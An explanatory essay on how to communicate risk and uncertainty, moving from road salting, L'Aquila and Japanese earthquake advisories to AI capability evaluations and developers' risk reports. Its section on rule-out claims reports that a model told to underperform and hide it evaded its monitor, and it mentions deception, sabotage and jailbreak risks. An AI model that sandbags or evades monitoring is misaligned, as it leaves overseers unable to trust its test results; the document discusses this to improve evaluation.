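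Under the cost-loss rule, students in the salting game did best by salting whenever the chance of freezing was above *C*/*L*, which was 1,000/5,000, or 20%.

For a rarer and more serious danger, let *C* be 5 and *L* be 500, both in millions of dollars. The precaution then pays at any probability above 1%. If the probability is 2%, doing nothing loses $10 million on average, twice the cost of acting. Over 100 such decisions, always acting would cost $500 million, while never acting would lose an expected $1 billion. Acting would be the correct decision every time, even though no disaster would have happened anyway in about 98 of the 100 cases, a false-alarm ratio of 98%.

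A short run of quiet outcomes is weak evidence that the warnings were wrong. If the risk really is 2% per decision, 20 decisions in a row have a 67% chance of passing without an event. If it is only 0.1%, as a sceptic might claim, the chance is 98%. Twenty quiet outcomes should therefore shift the odds towards the sceptic by a factor of only about 1.5.

The rule can also include the cry-wolf effect. If each false alarm costs a further *D* because people comply less with later warnings, acting pays when *p* is above (*C* + *D*)/(*L* + *D*). With *D* at $5 million, the threshold in the example rises from 1% to almost 2%, so acting at 2% barely pays. *Socio-meteorology* (2021), a study of flood warnings, repeats an argument that the thresholds of real weather warnings make sense only if false alarms carry such a cost. Missed events also damage trust, which is a reason to lower the threshold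 again.

Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026), in *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms*, applied the same reasoning to volcanoes. They estimate that acting on a computer forecast could have cut the losses from the 2014 eruption of Japan's Mount Ontake, which killed 63 people, by about 90%. This holds despite 40 false alarms, because closing hiking trails costs little compared with so many deaths. The estimate rests on one eruption and assumes that officials and hikers would have kept responding to the alarms. Ardid and colleagues also note that a precautionary policy can cost more than doing nothing in the short term and pays off only over a long period.

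### Precautions about AI

The first well-known precaution of this kind in AI was OpenAI's decision in February 2019 to withhold the full version of GPT-2, a text-writing model. The company explained in *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019) that people might misuse the model, for example to produce misleading news articles or impersonate others online. It released a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

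Critics called OpenAI's delayed release of the full GPT-2 model hype. The machine-learning researcher Anima Anandkumar accused the company of spreading fear and making it harder for other scientists to reproduce the work. In August, two graduate students at Brown University released their own copy of the full-sized model, so the delay gave limited protection. GPT-2 is very weak by today's standards, and people still cite it as an example of a company exaggerating the danger of its product.

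The defence is that the delay did little harm and that nobody knew how people would use such a model. OpenAI had said in February that it was not sure the decision was right, and called it an experiment. Journalists left out that caveat in headlines about an AI "too dangerous to release". But OpenAI did not estimate the probability or size of the harm, so nobody could check whether the delay met the cost-loss rule. The uneventful months after November, when anyone could use the full model, are more informative than the uneventful months before. They suggest that the risk from GPT-2 was low, though the decision could still have been reasonable given what OpenAI knew in February.

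Two decisions in 2025 had a firmer basis. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which included stronger protection against theft of the model and filters for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic had not determined that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, but could not clearly rule it out, as it had been able to do for every earlier model. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks, as having "High" capability in biology. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

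Both companies had published their thresholds in advance, and each released its product with safeguards aimed at a narrow subject. Most users lost little, although some biologists with legitimate questions would have been refused answers. When the burden of a precaution is this small compared with the possible harm, the cost-loss rule can justify it at a probability of a few per cent or less, without proof that a model has crossed the threshold. But readers can't tell whether "we cannot rule it out" means a 2% chance or a 60% chance.

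A company that warns about its model's abilities also advertises them, so the charge of hype applies here too. Safeguards cost the company money and annoy some customers, which gives it a reason not to issue empty warnings. But the publicity may be worth more than the safeguards cost, and a restricted model such as Claude Mythos Preview can still go to selected customers. Someone can also abuse the cost-loss rule by assuming a loss large enough to justify almost any precaution. Outsiders therefore need to see the evidence for the estimated probability and loss.

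False alarms about a model's dangerous capabilities are harder to identify than false alarms about storms. Evacuating a town doesn't change a hurricane's path, so people can see later whether the storm arrived. But a safeguard may prevent the attack. If nobody uses a model to build a weapon, the model may have been incapable of helping, nobody may have tried, or the safeguard may have worked.

Further tests of the model can distinguish the first explanation from the others. Anthropic said it would keep evaluating Claude Opus 4 and might remove or adjust the safeguards if it concluded the model was below the threshold. Without such follow-up, precautionary ratings can accumulate. OpenAI was still rating Astra as "High" as a precaution more than a year after doing the same for ChatGPT agent. Readers may ignore a rating that never changes, as programmers ignore a tool that keeps flagging harmless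 code.

### What to say beforehand

Both laboratory studies suggest giving a recommendation with a probability. In Bolton and Katok's game, players who received both made nearly as many good choices as the best group in each situation. But a low probability can discourage people from acting when they should. In LeClerc's earlier experiments, when the chance of freezing was about 17–23% and salting was worthwhile, students who saw the probability salted less often than students who saw only a temperature forecast. A director who hears "2%" may likewise conclude that no action is needed.

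Putting the break-even point next to the probability might prevent this, for example "The chance is about 2%, and the filter is worth its cost at anything above 1%." The evidence that this helps is thin. When Bolton and Katok explained how they had calculated their recommendations, players who already saw the probability chose no better. But their break-even point was 75%, so the result may not apply to a small chance of a very large loss. If the testers can't defend a precise probability, they can still say whether they think it is above or below the break-even point, and why.

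Whoever issues the warning should also say that probably nothing will happen, with or without the precaution, because a board that first hears this after a year without incidents will reasonably take it for an excuse.

Finally, the testers should state what would show that they were wrong. For a biology safeguard, this could be a laboratory trial in which novices do no better with the model than without it. They should set a date for the trial and say who can lift the safeguard if the result is reassuring. After the trial, they should report the result to everyone who received the original warning, including the people the safeguard inconvenienced.

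## How should a result that found no danger be reported?

A report that a test found no danger can mislead people as badly as a false alarm. In 2009, for example, an official told residents of L'Aquila, a city in central Italy, that a series of small earthquakes posed no danger, and six days later a large one killed 309 people.

### L'Aquila

Small earthquakes became more frequent around L'Aquila in January 2009, and some schools evacuated their pupils. The seismologist Thomas Jordan describes in *Lessons of L'Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2013) how a local technician then began predicting larger earthquakes from measurements of radon gas. The press reported his predictions widely and some people left their towns, although at least two of the predictions were false alarms. Government scientists replied that nobody had a proven way to predict earthquakes, that swarms of small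 earthquakes were common in the area and that the chance of a large one remained small. These statements were correct, but people stayed worried.

On 31 March, Italy's Civil Protection Department convened its Major Risk Commission, a panel of scientific advisers, in L'Aquila. In a wiretapped call before the meeting, the head of the department, Guido Bertolaso, told a local official that "we want to reassure the public" and described the meeting as "more of a media operation". He also said the experts would say that a hundred small tremors were better than silence, because they released energy and prevented a damaging one.

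At a short meeting, the commission's experts concluded more cautiously that they had no reason to consider a series of small earthquakes "a sure predictor of a strong event". Before that meeting, the department's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, had told a press conference that "the scientific community tells us there is no danger", because the tremors were discharging energy. He was neither a seismologist nor a member of the commission. Jordan considers the commission's statement correct but incomplete, and De Bernardinis's statement wrong.

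Late on 5 April a magnitude-3.9 tremor shook the city. People in the region often spend the night outdoors after a shock like that. Vincenzo Vittorini remembered the assurances that each tremor made a large earthquake less likely, and persuaded his wife and their frightened nine-year-old daughter to stay inside. At 3:32 a.m. on 6 April, a magnitude-6.3 earthquake brought down their building. The collapse killed his wife, his daughter and five other people.

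In 2010 prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists with manslaughter. A court convicted all seven in October 2012 and sentenced each to six years in prison. Two years later an appeal court acquitted the scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in 2015.

Prosecutors accused the defendants of a "generic and ineffective" risk assessment and of giving the public incomplete and contradictory information, so the alleged offence was bad reassurance. Many scientists instead saw the prosecution as punishment for failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do, and scientific societies from around the world protested to Italy's president on those grounds. The outcome of the appeal fits the first reading better, because the only conviction left was that of the man who had said there was no danger.

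Jordan sees no merit in prosecuting any of them, but he agrees that the authorities should have emphasised that the tremors had made a large earthquake more likely, perhaps by as much as a hundredfold. According to PreventionWeb's *Much to be learned from the L'Aquila tragedy*, the geophysicist John McCloskey believes that far fewer people would have died if scientists trained in communicating uncertainty had been talking to a public that understood the hazard. Nobody can verify that, but Vittorini's story shows how it could be true.

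### A hundred times more likely, and still unlikely

After the earthquake, the Italian government asked ten scientists from nine countries, with Jordan as chair, how to handle such situations better. Their report, *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, Chen and colleagues, 2011), is about a practice in which scientists continually update official information about the chance of damaging earthquakes and the authorities publish it so that people can prepare.

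This kind of forecast gives the probability of an earthquake, whereas a prediction states that one will happen. Forecasting is possible because one earthquake makes others nearby more likely for a while. The commission found that, under favourable conditions, statistical models can detect a rise in the chance to between 100 and 1,000 times its long-term average. Even then, the chance of a large earthquake is typically below 1% per day.

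Suppose the chance of a large earthquake in a given week is normally 1 in 100,000 and a swarm of tremors raises it to 1 in 1,000. A report can accurately give either the relative or the absolute risk, but each is misleading by itself. People told only that a large earthquake is "a hundred times more likely than usual" may think one is coming, although 999 such weeks in 1,000 pass without one. If they hear only that there is "a 99.9% chance of no large earthquake", they may think nothing has changed.

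The cost-loss rule shows why people need both figures. If the earthquake would cause €1 billion of avoidable harm, the expected loss is €10,000 in a normal week and €1 million in the week of the swarm. The rise can justify opening sports halls for people who live in weak buildings, but not emptying the city at a cost of €50 million. People can't rule out the evacuation if they know only the relative figure, and they may not see why the halls should open if they know only that an earthquake is very unlikely.

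The authorities in L'Aquila were drawn into the yes-or-no question of whether a larger earthquake would come. They had no conclusive answer, but they made soothing remarks that many residents took as a promise that it would not. To prevent this, the commission wanted scientists to supply probabilities and officials to decide how to act on them. It also recommended publishing forecasts in quiet periods, so that people would know what probability was normal, and setting alert thresholds in advance by weighing costs and benefits.

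The commission acknowledged that nobody in the six countries it examined had systematically studied which precautions suit a risk that has risen steeply but remains small. It also found no convincing evidence that short-term forecasts added much protection beyond that provided by long-term forecasts, which guide building codes.

### Japan's advisories

Japan has since tried this on a national scale. A magnitude-7.3 earthquake struck two days before the nearby magnitude-9.0 earthquake of March 2011. Yasumoto (2026), in *令和６年８月の南海トラフ地震臨時情報発表に伴う住民の反応と課題*, explains that this and similar cases worldwide led to a system of advisories, in which the government asks people to take extra care for a week after an earthquake of about magnitude 7 strikes near certain major faults.

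The first advisory for the Nankai Trough, a fault zone off Japan's southern coast, came on 8 August 2024 after a magnitude-7.1 earthquake. The main announcement (reproduced in symposium material from Waseda University) described the chance of a huge earthquake as relatively higher than normal but gave no figure. The Japan Times (2024) put the chance at about 0.5% to 0.6% over one week. Official estimates at the time gave a 70–80% chance within 30 years, or a little under 0.1% per week if the risk is constant. The risk had therefore risen roughly sixfold, to around 1 in 200. The newspaper also interviewed a critic, Hashimoto, who argued that advisories about such small chances could cause needless disruption and, if frequent, complacency.

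Yasumoto's *南海トラフ地震臨時情報における住民の反応、フォローアップ調査* reports two online surveys about the August advisory, one within three days and one three months later. In the first survey, 83% of people in the official at-risk area had heard the advisory. The table shows what some of them did next.

| Response among those who had heard | Share |
|---|---|
| Got more information from television | 63% |
| Checked supplies such as food and water | 21% |
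| Checked that furniture was secure | 9% |
| Changed travel or leisure plans | 2% |
| Left home | 1% |
| Did nothing | 20% |

The 80% who did something include people who only watched the news, so the share who prepared for an earthquake was much smaller. In the second survey, whose figures are preliminary, 75% of those who had heard the advisory understood correctly that an earthquake was more likely than usual, and only 19% mistook it for a prediction, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why so few prepared. Among people across Japan who had heard the advisory and had unsecured furniture, only about 2% secured it.

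Other people took more precautions than officials had asked for. About three quarters of the 98 at-risk respondents who had planned to go to the sea changed or cancelled their plans, even though officials had said that swimming there was fine.

Naoya Sekiya, a professor at the university centre that ran the surveys, blamed an ambiguous message. In Jiji Press' *8割認知も2割「行動せず」 南海トラフ臨時情報* (2024), he suggested that the permission to carry on with daily life had made a stronger impression than the call for caution. The later survey does not clearly support him, since 66% remembered being told to recheck their preparations and only 47% remembered being told to live as normal. But people were recalling the message after three months, so their answers are weak evidence of what they noticed at the time.

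Jiji Press' *市町村「制度認知せず」12% 南海トラフ臨時情報* describes a government survey in which more than 60% of municipalities at risk said they had been confused about how to respond to the advisory. This matters more for boards and regulators than the household figures, because municipal officials were responsible for acting on it.

A separate advisory system covers the coast off Hokkaido and Sanriku in the north, and the authorities first used it on 9 December 2025. The Cabinet Office's *北海道・三陸沖後発地震注意情報の防災対応力向上に向けた取組について* (2026) reports surveys of 189 local governments and 3,500 residents. Of the local governments, 86% said they had passed on the advice smoothly. The figure was 89% among municipalities whose disaster plans covered the advisory and 79% among those without such a plan, a modest difference that other factors could explain.

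Residents were harder to persuade to act. In the same surveys, 35% had not prepared beforehand and did nothing, and another 22% did nothing because they were already prepared. Sato, Shinka and Imamura (2026), in *後発地震注意情報を受けてとるべき行動のポイント*, asked 12,754 people about three special precautions, such as going to bed ready to flee. Depending on the precaution, 58–66% never took it and only 2–4% took it every day for the week.

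*ＲＥＩＣニュース No.35* (2026), a newsletter from the Japanese earthquake-information nonprofit REIC, confirms that no huge earthquake occurred that week. The Cabinet Office called the advisory a practice swing rather than a swing and a miss. That is a fair description of a warning about a 1% risk, but it would be more persuasive if more people had used the advisory to practise preparing for an earthquake.

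When the Japan Meteorological Agency issued another northern advisory on 20 April 2026, it gave both the relative and the absolute risk. Its *北海道・三陸沖後発地震注意情報について* (2026) describes the chance of a huge earthquake as higher than normal but still only about one in a hundred. Yamaguchi (2026) also reported the 1% chance to readers abroad in *Japan warns of slightly increased risk of mega-quake*.

Even a specialist trying to prevent a misunderstanding can slip from "we saw no sign" to "it won't happen". In the most recent example, an earthquake injured 24 people in and around Aichi Prefecture on 8 November 2026, and an expert panel saw no change suggesting that a Nankai Trough earthquake had become more likely. News On Japan's *Major Earthquake Could Strike Japan at Any Time* quotes the chair, Naoshi Hirata, warning that this "does not mean a Nankai Trough earthquake will not happen". But in the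 same English version of his remarks, he also says that the Aichi earthquake "will not lead to" one, which is a stronger claim than the panel's finding.

### Ruling out an ability in an AI model

A rule-out claim is a statement that a model lacks a dangerous ability or has not reached a threshold. Developers make such claims to justify releasing a model with fewer safeguards. The wording can hide large differences in how strong these claims are.

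| Claim | Evidence it needs | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "We found no sign of the ability" | The tasks, the number of attempts and the results | The test was too weak |
| "We tested hard enough that we would have found it" | Elicitation at least as good as a serious attacker's, and proof that the test finds the ability in models that have it | This model hides the ability better than those models did |
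| "The ability is absent" | Good reason to think that the model lacks something every route to the harm requires | Someone finds another route or supplies the missing part |

Apollo Research made only the weakest of these claims about OpenAI's Astra. It declined to treat low rates of deception and sabotage as substantial evidence either way.

To claim that they would have found the ability, testers have to check that their test can detect it when a model is hiding it. They can take a model that has the ability, train or instruct it to hide the ability, and see whether colleagues who haven't been told can bring it out. OpenAI did something similar when it told Astra to underperform and conceal that it was doing so, and its monitor missed most of the deliberate errors. If that monitor found no deliberate errors in an ordinary test, OpenAI could therefore make only the weakest claim.

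Testing alone can hardly establish that an ability is absent, because nobody can try every prompt, tool and method of further training. The best available argument is that the model fails at steps that are much easier than the harmful task but essential to it. If a model can't find simple flaws in undefended software, even with hints and expert help, it is very unlikely to break into a hardened browser. As models master these easier steps, developers have to make weaker claims. Anthropic, for example, said it could no longer clearly rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold.

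A director who asks "Is it safe, yes or no?" puts the testers in the same position as the scientists in L'Aquila. The testers can avoid false assurance by saying which of the three claims their evidence supports. They should also check the launch announcement against that claim, especially if it was written before the tests were finished.

### What thirty failures show

Suppose a model tries a dangerous task 30 times and fails every time. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts would therefore produce this clean record about 4% of the time, and one that succeeds in 5% of attempts would do so about 21% of the time.

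Statisticians have a shortcut for this, the rule of three. After *n* attempts with no successes, the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is about 3/*n*. To derive it, find the *p* at which the chance of *n* failures is 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This gives *np* ≈ 3, or *p* ≈ 3/*n*. The upper limit on the true rate is therefore about 10% after 30 attempts and 1% after 300.

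A 10% success rate per attempt can understate the risk, because attackers can often try again. If attempts are independent and failures have little consequence for the attacker, someone who makes 20 attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. The single-attempt rate matters more for attacks that are likely to be detected when they fail.

The rule also assumes that the 30 attempts are independent and resemble what an attacker would do. Ten attempts at each of three tasks provide less information than 30 independent attempts, because the model may fail all ten attempts at a task for the same reason. Weak elicitation raises the limit further. If the model would succeed twice as often with attackers' tools and instructions as with the testers', the limit is nearer 20%, and the testers usually don't know the right multiplier.

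Some flaws affect every attempt, such as a broken tool or a model that deliberately underperforms, and then more attempts don't help. Suppose that before testing, experts think there is a 20% chance that the model has the ability. If the test would miss it half the time because of such a flaw, a clean result lowers the chance only to 11%:

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 0.11

Suppose the testers first try their method on ten models with a hidden ability and find it in all ten. The miss rate could still be as high as about 26%, by the same reasoning that limits the success rate after 30 failures. At that rate, a clean result would lower the chance that the model has the ability from 20% to about 6%. Beyond a certain point, checking the test is therefore a better use of effort than repeating it.

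### When the result expires

Japan's special earthquake precautions last for a fixed period. The April 2026 advisory for northern Japan ended after a week, but officials still asked residents to prepare for a huge earthquake, as Jiji Press' *Quake Advisory Lifted 1 Week after Major Temblor off Northeastern Japan* (2026) reports. People seem able to understand that they should stay prepared after the precautions end. When the August 2024 precautions ended, 41% of at-risk residents who heard the news felt relieved and 29% wondered whether it was really safe to relax, but only 4% thought they no longer needed to prepare.

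A rule-out claim should have an end date too, because people find better ways over time to draw out what an AI model can do. Earthquake warnings expire for the opposite reason, which is that the extra risk after an earthquake fades. After its end date, a rule-out claim should revert to "we don't know" until someone repeats the test. Otherwise people can keep using a result from last spring to justify decisions about a model that now has better tools and many more users.

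Anthropic's October 2024 safety policy included a limit of this kind. It required a new assessment once six months' worth of improvements in further training and elicitation had accumulated. Six months now looks long, given that in August 2026 OpenAI's assessment of Astra's cyber abilities went from "cannot rule out" to "meets" in under four weeks.

Some events should prompt testers to re-examine a finding of no danger before the scheduled review date. The clearest is a change to the model, such as further training or access to new tools. Testers should also look again if they learn that the model behaved differently because it recognised the test, if a similar model turns out to have the dangerous ability, or if outsiders get a much better result on the same test. The report should name someone to watch for these events, since the original testers may have moved on to the next model.

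Expiry dates could force a developer with many models to spend much of its testing budget on repeat tests, and a rushed repeat might renew a claim that needed closer examination. Developers can limit this burden by setting short validity periods only where an error would be serious and the model nearly succeeded at the task. They can wait longer to retest a model that failed at the easiest steps.

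A short statement can include all of this: "The model failed all 30 attempts, but its true success rate could still be as high as about 10%, or higher with better tools. We have not checked whether this test would expose a hidden ability. The result applies to the current version until 1 March, or until the model gains new tools."

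## Should the size of a risk be given in words, numbers or pictures?

AI developers mostly describe the size of a risk in words such as "low" or "very low". These verbal probabilities are natural to write and easy to read, but people take the same words to mean very different probabilities, often without noticing.

### What "unlikely" means to different people

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies judged an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet satellite states that year to be "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalls that the head of the State Department's planning staff later asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent, who had helped to approve it, said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The planner was startled because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what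 odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20–80 to 80–20.

Kent and a colleague matched phrases to numbers on a scale. "Almost certain" meant a 93% chance, give or take about 6 points, and "almost certainly not" meant 7%, give or take about 5. They kept "possible" for events whose chance analysts could not estimate, and ruled out adding modifiers such as "serious" to it. Some colleagues, whom Kent called "poets", objected that the scale gave language a bogus precision, and he gave up hope of getting everyone to use it.

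Other organisations have since adopted fixed scales. In the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), "very unlikely" means a chance below 10% and "very likely" a chance above 90%. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a study of whether the public understands these terms, with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. People read eight sentences from the reports and estimated the probability the IPCC meant. In all 25 samples, their estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

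Readers interpreted probability terms more accurately when the numbers appeared beside the words, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". In one of Budescu's experiments, 40% of estimates matched the official scale with this format, compared with 27% when readers had a link to a table of definitions, which they opened only about one time in eight. The definitions also caused some of the mismatch. When Budescu and his colleagues redefined the terms to fit ordinary usage, agreement rose from 26% to about 40%.

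Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, ran a similar experiment in which 924 people read sentences from US intelligence reports. They measured how much the range of probabilities each reader gave a phrase overlapped with the official range. The average overlap was 32% when readers saw only the words and 66% when the official range followed in brackets. A link to a table, or a box that appeared when readers moved the mouse over the phrase, helped much less.

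One IPCC author, N. H. Ravindranath, saw no need to change the terms. He told Verma, Howgego and Padma that policymakers from 195 countries had understood them and that none had raised a serious objection. But Kent's colleagues hadn't objected to "serious possibility" either, though they understood it differently. The experiments mostly tested the public, so they don't show how often officials misread such terms, but the Yugoslav estimate shows that specialists can misread them too.

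Two phrases can also have different effects even when people take them to mean the same chance. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues asked people to complete sentences about a possible flood. People put the chance at 15–19% for both "it is unlikely" and "there is a small possibility", but 91% completed the first with a reason why the flood would not happen, compared with only 21% for the second. For "the likelihood is low", 86% gave a reason against. A numerical range of 10–33% drew attention to the possibility that the event would happen. A rating of "very low risk" is similar in form to "the likelihood is low", so it may lead directors to think of reasons why a disaster won't happen.

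### How numbers affect decisions and trust

In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) tested whether people without training can use probabilities. In three experiments, participants decided whether to salt roads. Some saw only the forecast low temperature, while others also saw the probability of freezing, advice on whether to salt, or both.

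People who saw the probability made better decisions overall, despite the reluctance to act on low probabilities described earlier. They generally salted more often when it was worthwhile and less often when it wasn't, and they trusted the forecast more. People who saw only a temperature grew reluctant to act when the forecasts became less accurate, but seeing the probability reduced this effect. As in the later study, advice worked best alongside a probability. *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2011) suggests one reason for the greater trust: a forecast may seem more correct if the weather falls within a range it gave.

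Many experts fear that admitting uncertainty will cost them trust. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, some participants read only that the UK had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or were told that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

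The table gives the combined results of the four experiments. The effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers normally vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Effect on | Numerical range | Statement in words |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.21 |

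Giving a range barely reduced trust in the source, while a vague statement reduced it more and gave readers less information. Adding only the word "estimated" did not make the number seem more uncertain. The researchers then ran a field experiment with 1,531 readers of a live BBC News article about unemployment. Those who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure slightly less certain than those who saw "3.9%" alone, but did not trust it or the statisticians less.

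Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same among 10,519 people in 12 countries. In their text, about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care for COVID-19, with a wide range of 10% to 34%. Giving the range slightly lowered trust in the number but not in the source. A second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, found a similarly small effect for projections of future deaths.

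These were ranges around statistics that someone could measure or project from data. A range for the chance of an AI catastrophe would rest mostly on judgement, and readers might trust it less. That would be right if the judgement were weak, since the aim is for people to trust a figure as much as it deserves.

### The forecast cone

Pictures can show a range without requiring readers to interpret a percentage, but readers may misunderstand what the shape represents. For example, the US National Hurricane Center's forecast cone starts at a storm's current position and widens over the following days. The agency has traditionally sized the cone so that about two-thirds of its recent forecast errors would fall inside. The storm's centre should therefore move outside the cone fairly often, and wind, rain and flooding can extend far beyond the edge even when the centre stays inside.

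*Misinterpretations of the "Cone of Uncertainty" in Florida during the 2004 Hurricane Season* (Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2007) describes how people misread the cone. Some took its edge as the limit of the danger. Others looked mainly at the line down the middle, which marks the most likely track. Before Hurricane Charley, that line pointed towards Tampa, and many people further south were surprised when the storm came ashore near Punta Gorda, which had been inside the cone all along.

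The cone's widening shape causes another mistake. *Effects of Ensemble and Summary Displays on Interpretations of Geospatial Uncertainty Data* (Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr, 2017) found that people who saw a cone tended to think the storm itself would grow. A display of many possible tracks reduced this error, but people then expected more damage at a place if one of the tracks happened to run through it, although the tracks were only a sample.

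A shaded band around a forecast of a model's abilities can lead to similar mistakes. A director may take the top of the band as the most the model could do. A caption can help by giving the chance that the true value lies outside the band and listing anything the band leaves out, such as the effect of better tools.

### How a coloured grid can rank risks wrongly

Companies often present risks to their boards in a risk matrix, a grid of green, amber and red cells with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, proved that such grids can rate a smaller risk higher than a larger one.

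Suppose a company sorts risks into three bands by yearly chance (below 1%, 1–10% and above 10%) and three by harm (below $10 million, $10–100 million and above $100 million). A cell in the resulting grid is red if one measure is in the top band and the other is at least in the middle band. It is amber if both are in the middle band, or if one is in the top band and the other in the bottom. The remaining cells are green. Here is how three invented risks would appear.

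| Risk | Chance per year | Harm | Average yearly loss | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing campaign | 11% | $11 million | $1.2 million | Red |
| Ransomware attack | 9% | $90 million | $8.1 million | Amber |
| Attack on a power grid | 0.9% | $10 billion | $90 million | Amber |

The board would deal with phishing first, although the ransomware attack has almost seven times phishing's average loss and the grid attack about 74 times. The top band for harm has no upper limit, so a $10 billion loss falls in the same band as a $101 million loss.

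Moving the boundaries between the bands would not solve the problem. The red cell containing phishing and the amber cell containing ransomware share an edge, where the chance is 10%. Along that edge the harm rises from $10 million to $100 million, so the average loss rises tenfold. A risk just inside the red cell near the $10 million end must therefore be smaller than one just inside the amber cell near the $100 million end. The same happens wherever two cells of different colours share an edge. Cox used this argument to show that a matrix can rank every red risk above every green one only if red and green cells never share an edge. Even then, amber risks can be in the wrong order.

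Cox also found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks. When likelier risks are less harmful, using a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. The risks from dangerous AI capabilities often fit this pattern, because minor misuse is common and a catastrophe would be rare.

A matrix can still help a group notice that its members disagree about a risk, and a board may reasonably care about more than average loss. But the colour doesn't show the estimates that someone used to choose the cell. A company that has those estimates should print them next to the colour. A colour chosen without estimates is based on a guess that the board can't examine.

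### Four ratings without numbers

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report*, its first under the third version of its safety policy, covers four threats and gives each an overall rating.

| Threat | What is at stake, according to Anthropic | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| An AI model sabotages an organisation that relies on it | A much higher chance of a later global catastrophe | Very low but not negligible |
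| AI automates research and development | Possibly several times as much as in any other threat | Very low |
| People with limited resources make known chemical or biological weapons | Mass deaths and enormous economic damage | Very low but not negligible |
| Better-resourced groups make novel ones | Damage far beyond that of COVID-19 | Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic gave no probabilities for these ratings. "Very low but not negligible" presumably means a greater risk than "very low", but a reader can't tell whether the difference is twofold or a hundredfold. A reader also can't tell how much the ratings reflect the size of the harm as well as its likelihood. If automated research could do several times as much damage as the other threats, a "very low" chance of it might matter more than a somewhat higher chance of one of the others.

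An earlier explanation of one rating doesn't settle this, because it replaces one undefined term with another. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that "very low but not negligible" meant two older models did not pose a "significant risk" of contributing "significantly" to later catastrophes. The fourth rating resembles the vague statements in the trust experiments, because "substantial uncertainty" could mean a risk twice as high as "low" or a thousand times as high.

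Anthropic did use numbers for some narrower questions. It had predicted that the public would have access to a highly effective universal jailbreak on at most one day in every five to ten. A universal jailbreak is a method of getting round a model's safeguards on many different questions. In February Anthropic reported that it knew of no highly effective one being publicly available in more than six months. It might have missed some, but the prediction was specific enough to check.

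### From sixteen staff to "very low"

The "very low" rating for automated research shows how much of the evidence a verbal rating can leave out. Anthropic reasoned that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, was far from able to automate all AI research work, and it used AI research as an early indicator for other fields.

Anthropic's automated tests could no longer rule out that the model had the ability of an entry-level researcher. The model had scored close to the maximum on most tasks in one set of research problems. On another set it scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 mark below which Anthropic would have ruled out that ability. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 technical staff whether, with improved tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. According to the risk report, no participant believed that the model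 met Anthropic's threshold of a more than 50% chance.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines the survey, in which the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 1% would have had to choose the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%. The survey could therefore show that staff thought replacement less likely than not, but not that they thought it very unlikely.

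Five of the 16 had first chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had since become more pessimistic about the model. One of the five never answered directly, but Anthropic counted that person among those who thought the model fell short. METR suggested it would be more accurate to say that one participant did not directly answer and the other 15 put the chance below 50% after follow-up.

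Contacting only the people who gave worrying answers could also have biased the result, since staff may find it harder to give such answers in conversation. METR rated this a minor issue and saw no reason to think Anthropic had applied strong pressure, though METR had received only summaries of the conversations. The survey's wording may also have discouraged worrying answers, because it introduced the key question by asking about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

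METR also doubted that staff can judge such things accurately. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument, because AI could speed up research dangerously before it can do all of the research itself. For example, humans might still choose the direction while AI runs every experiment.

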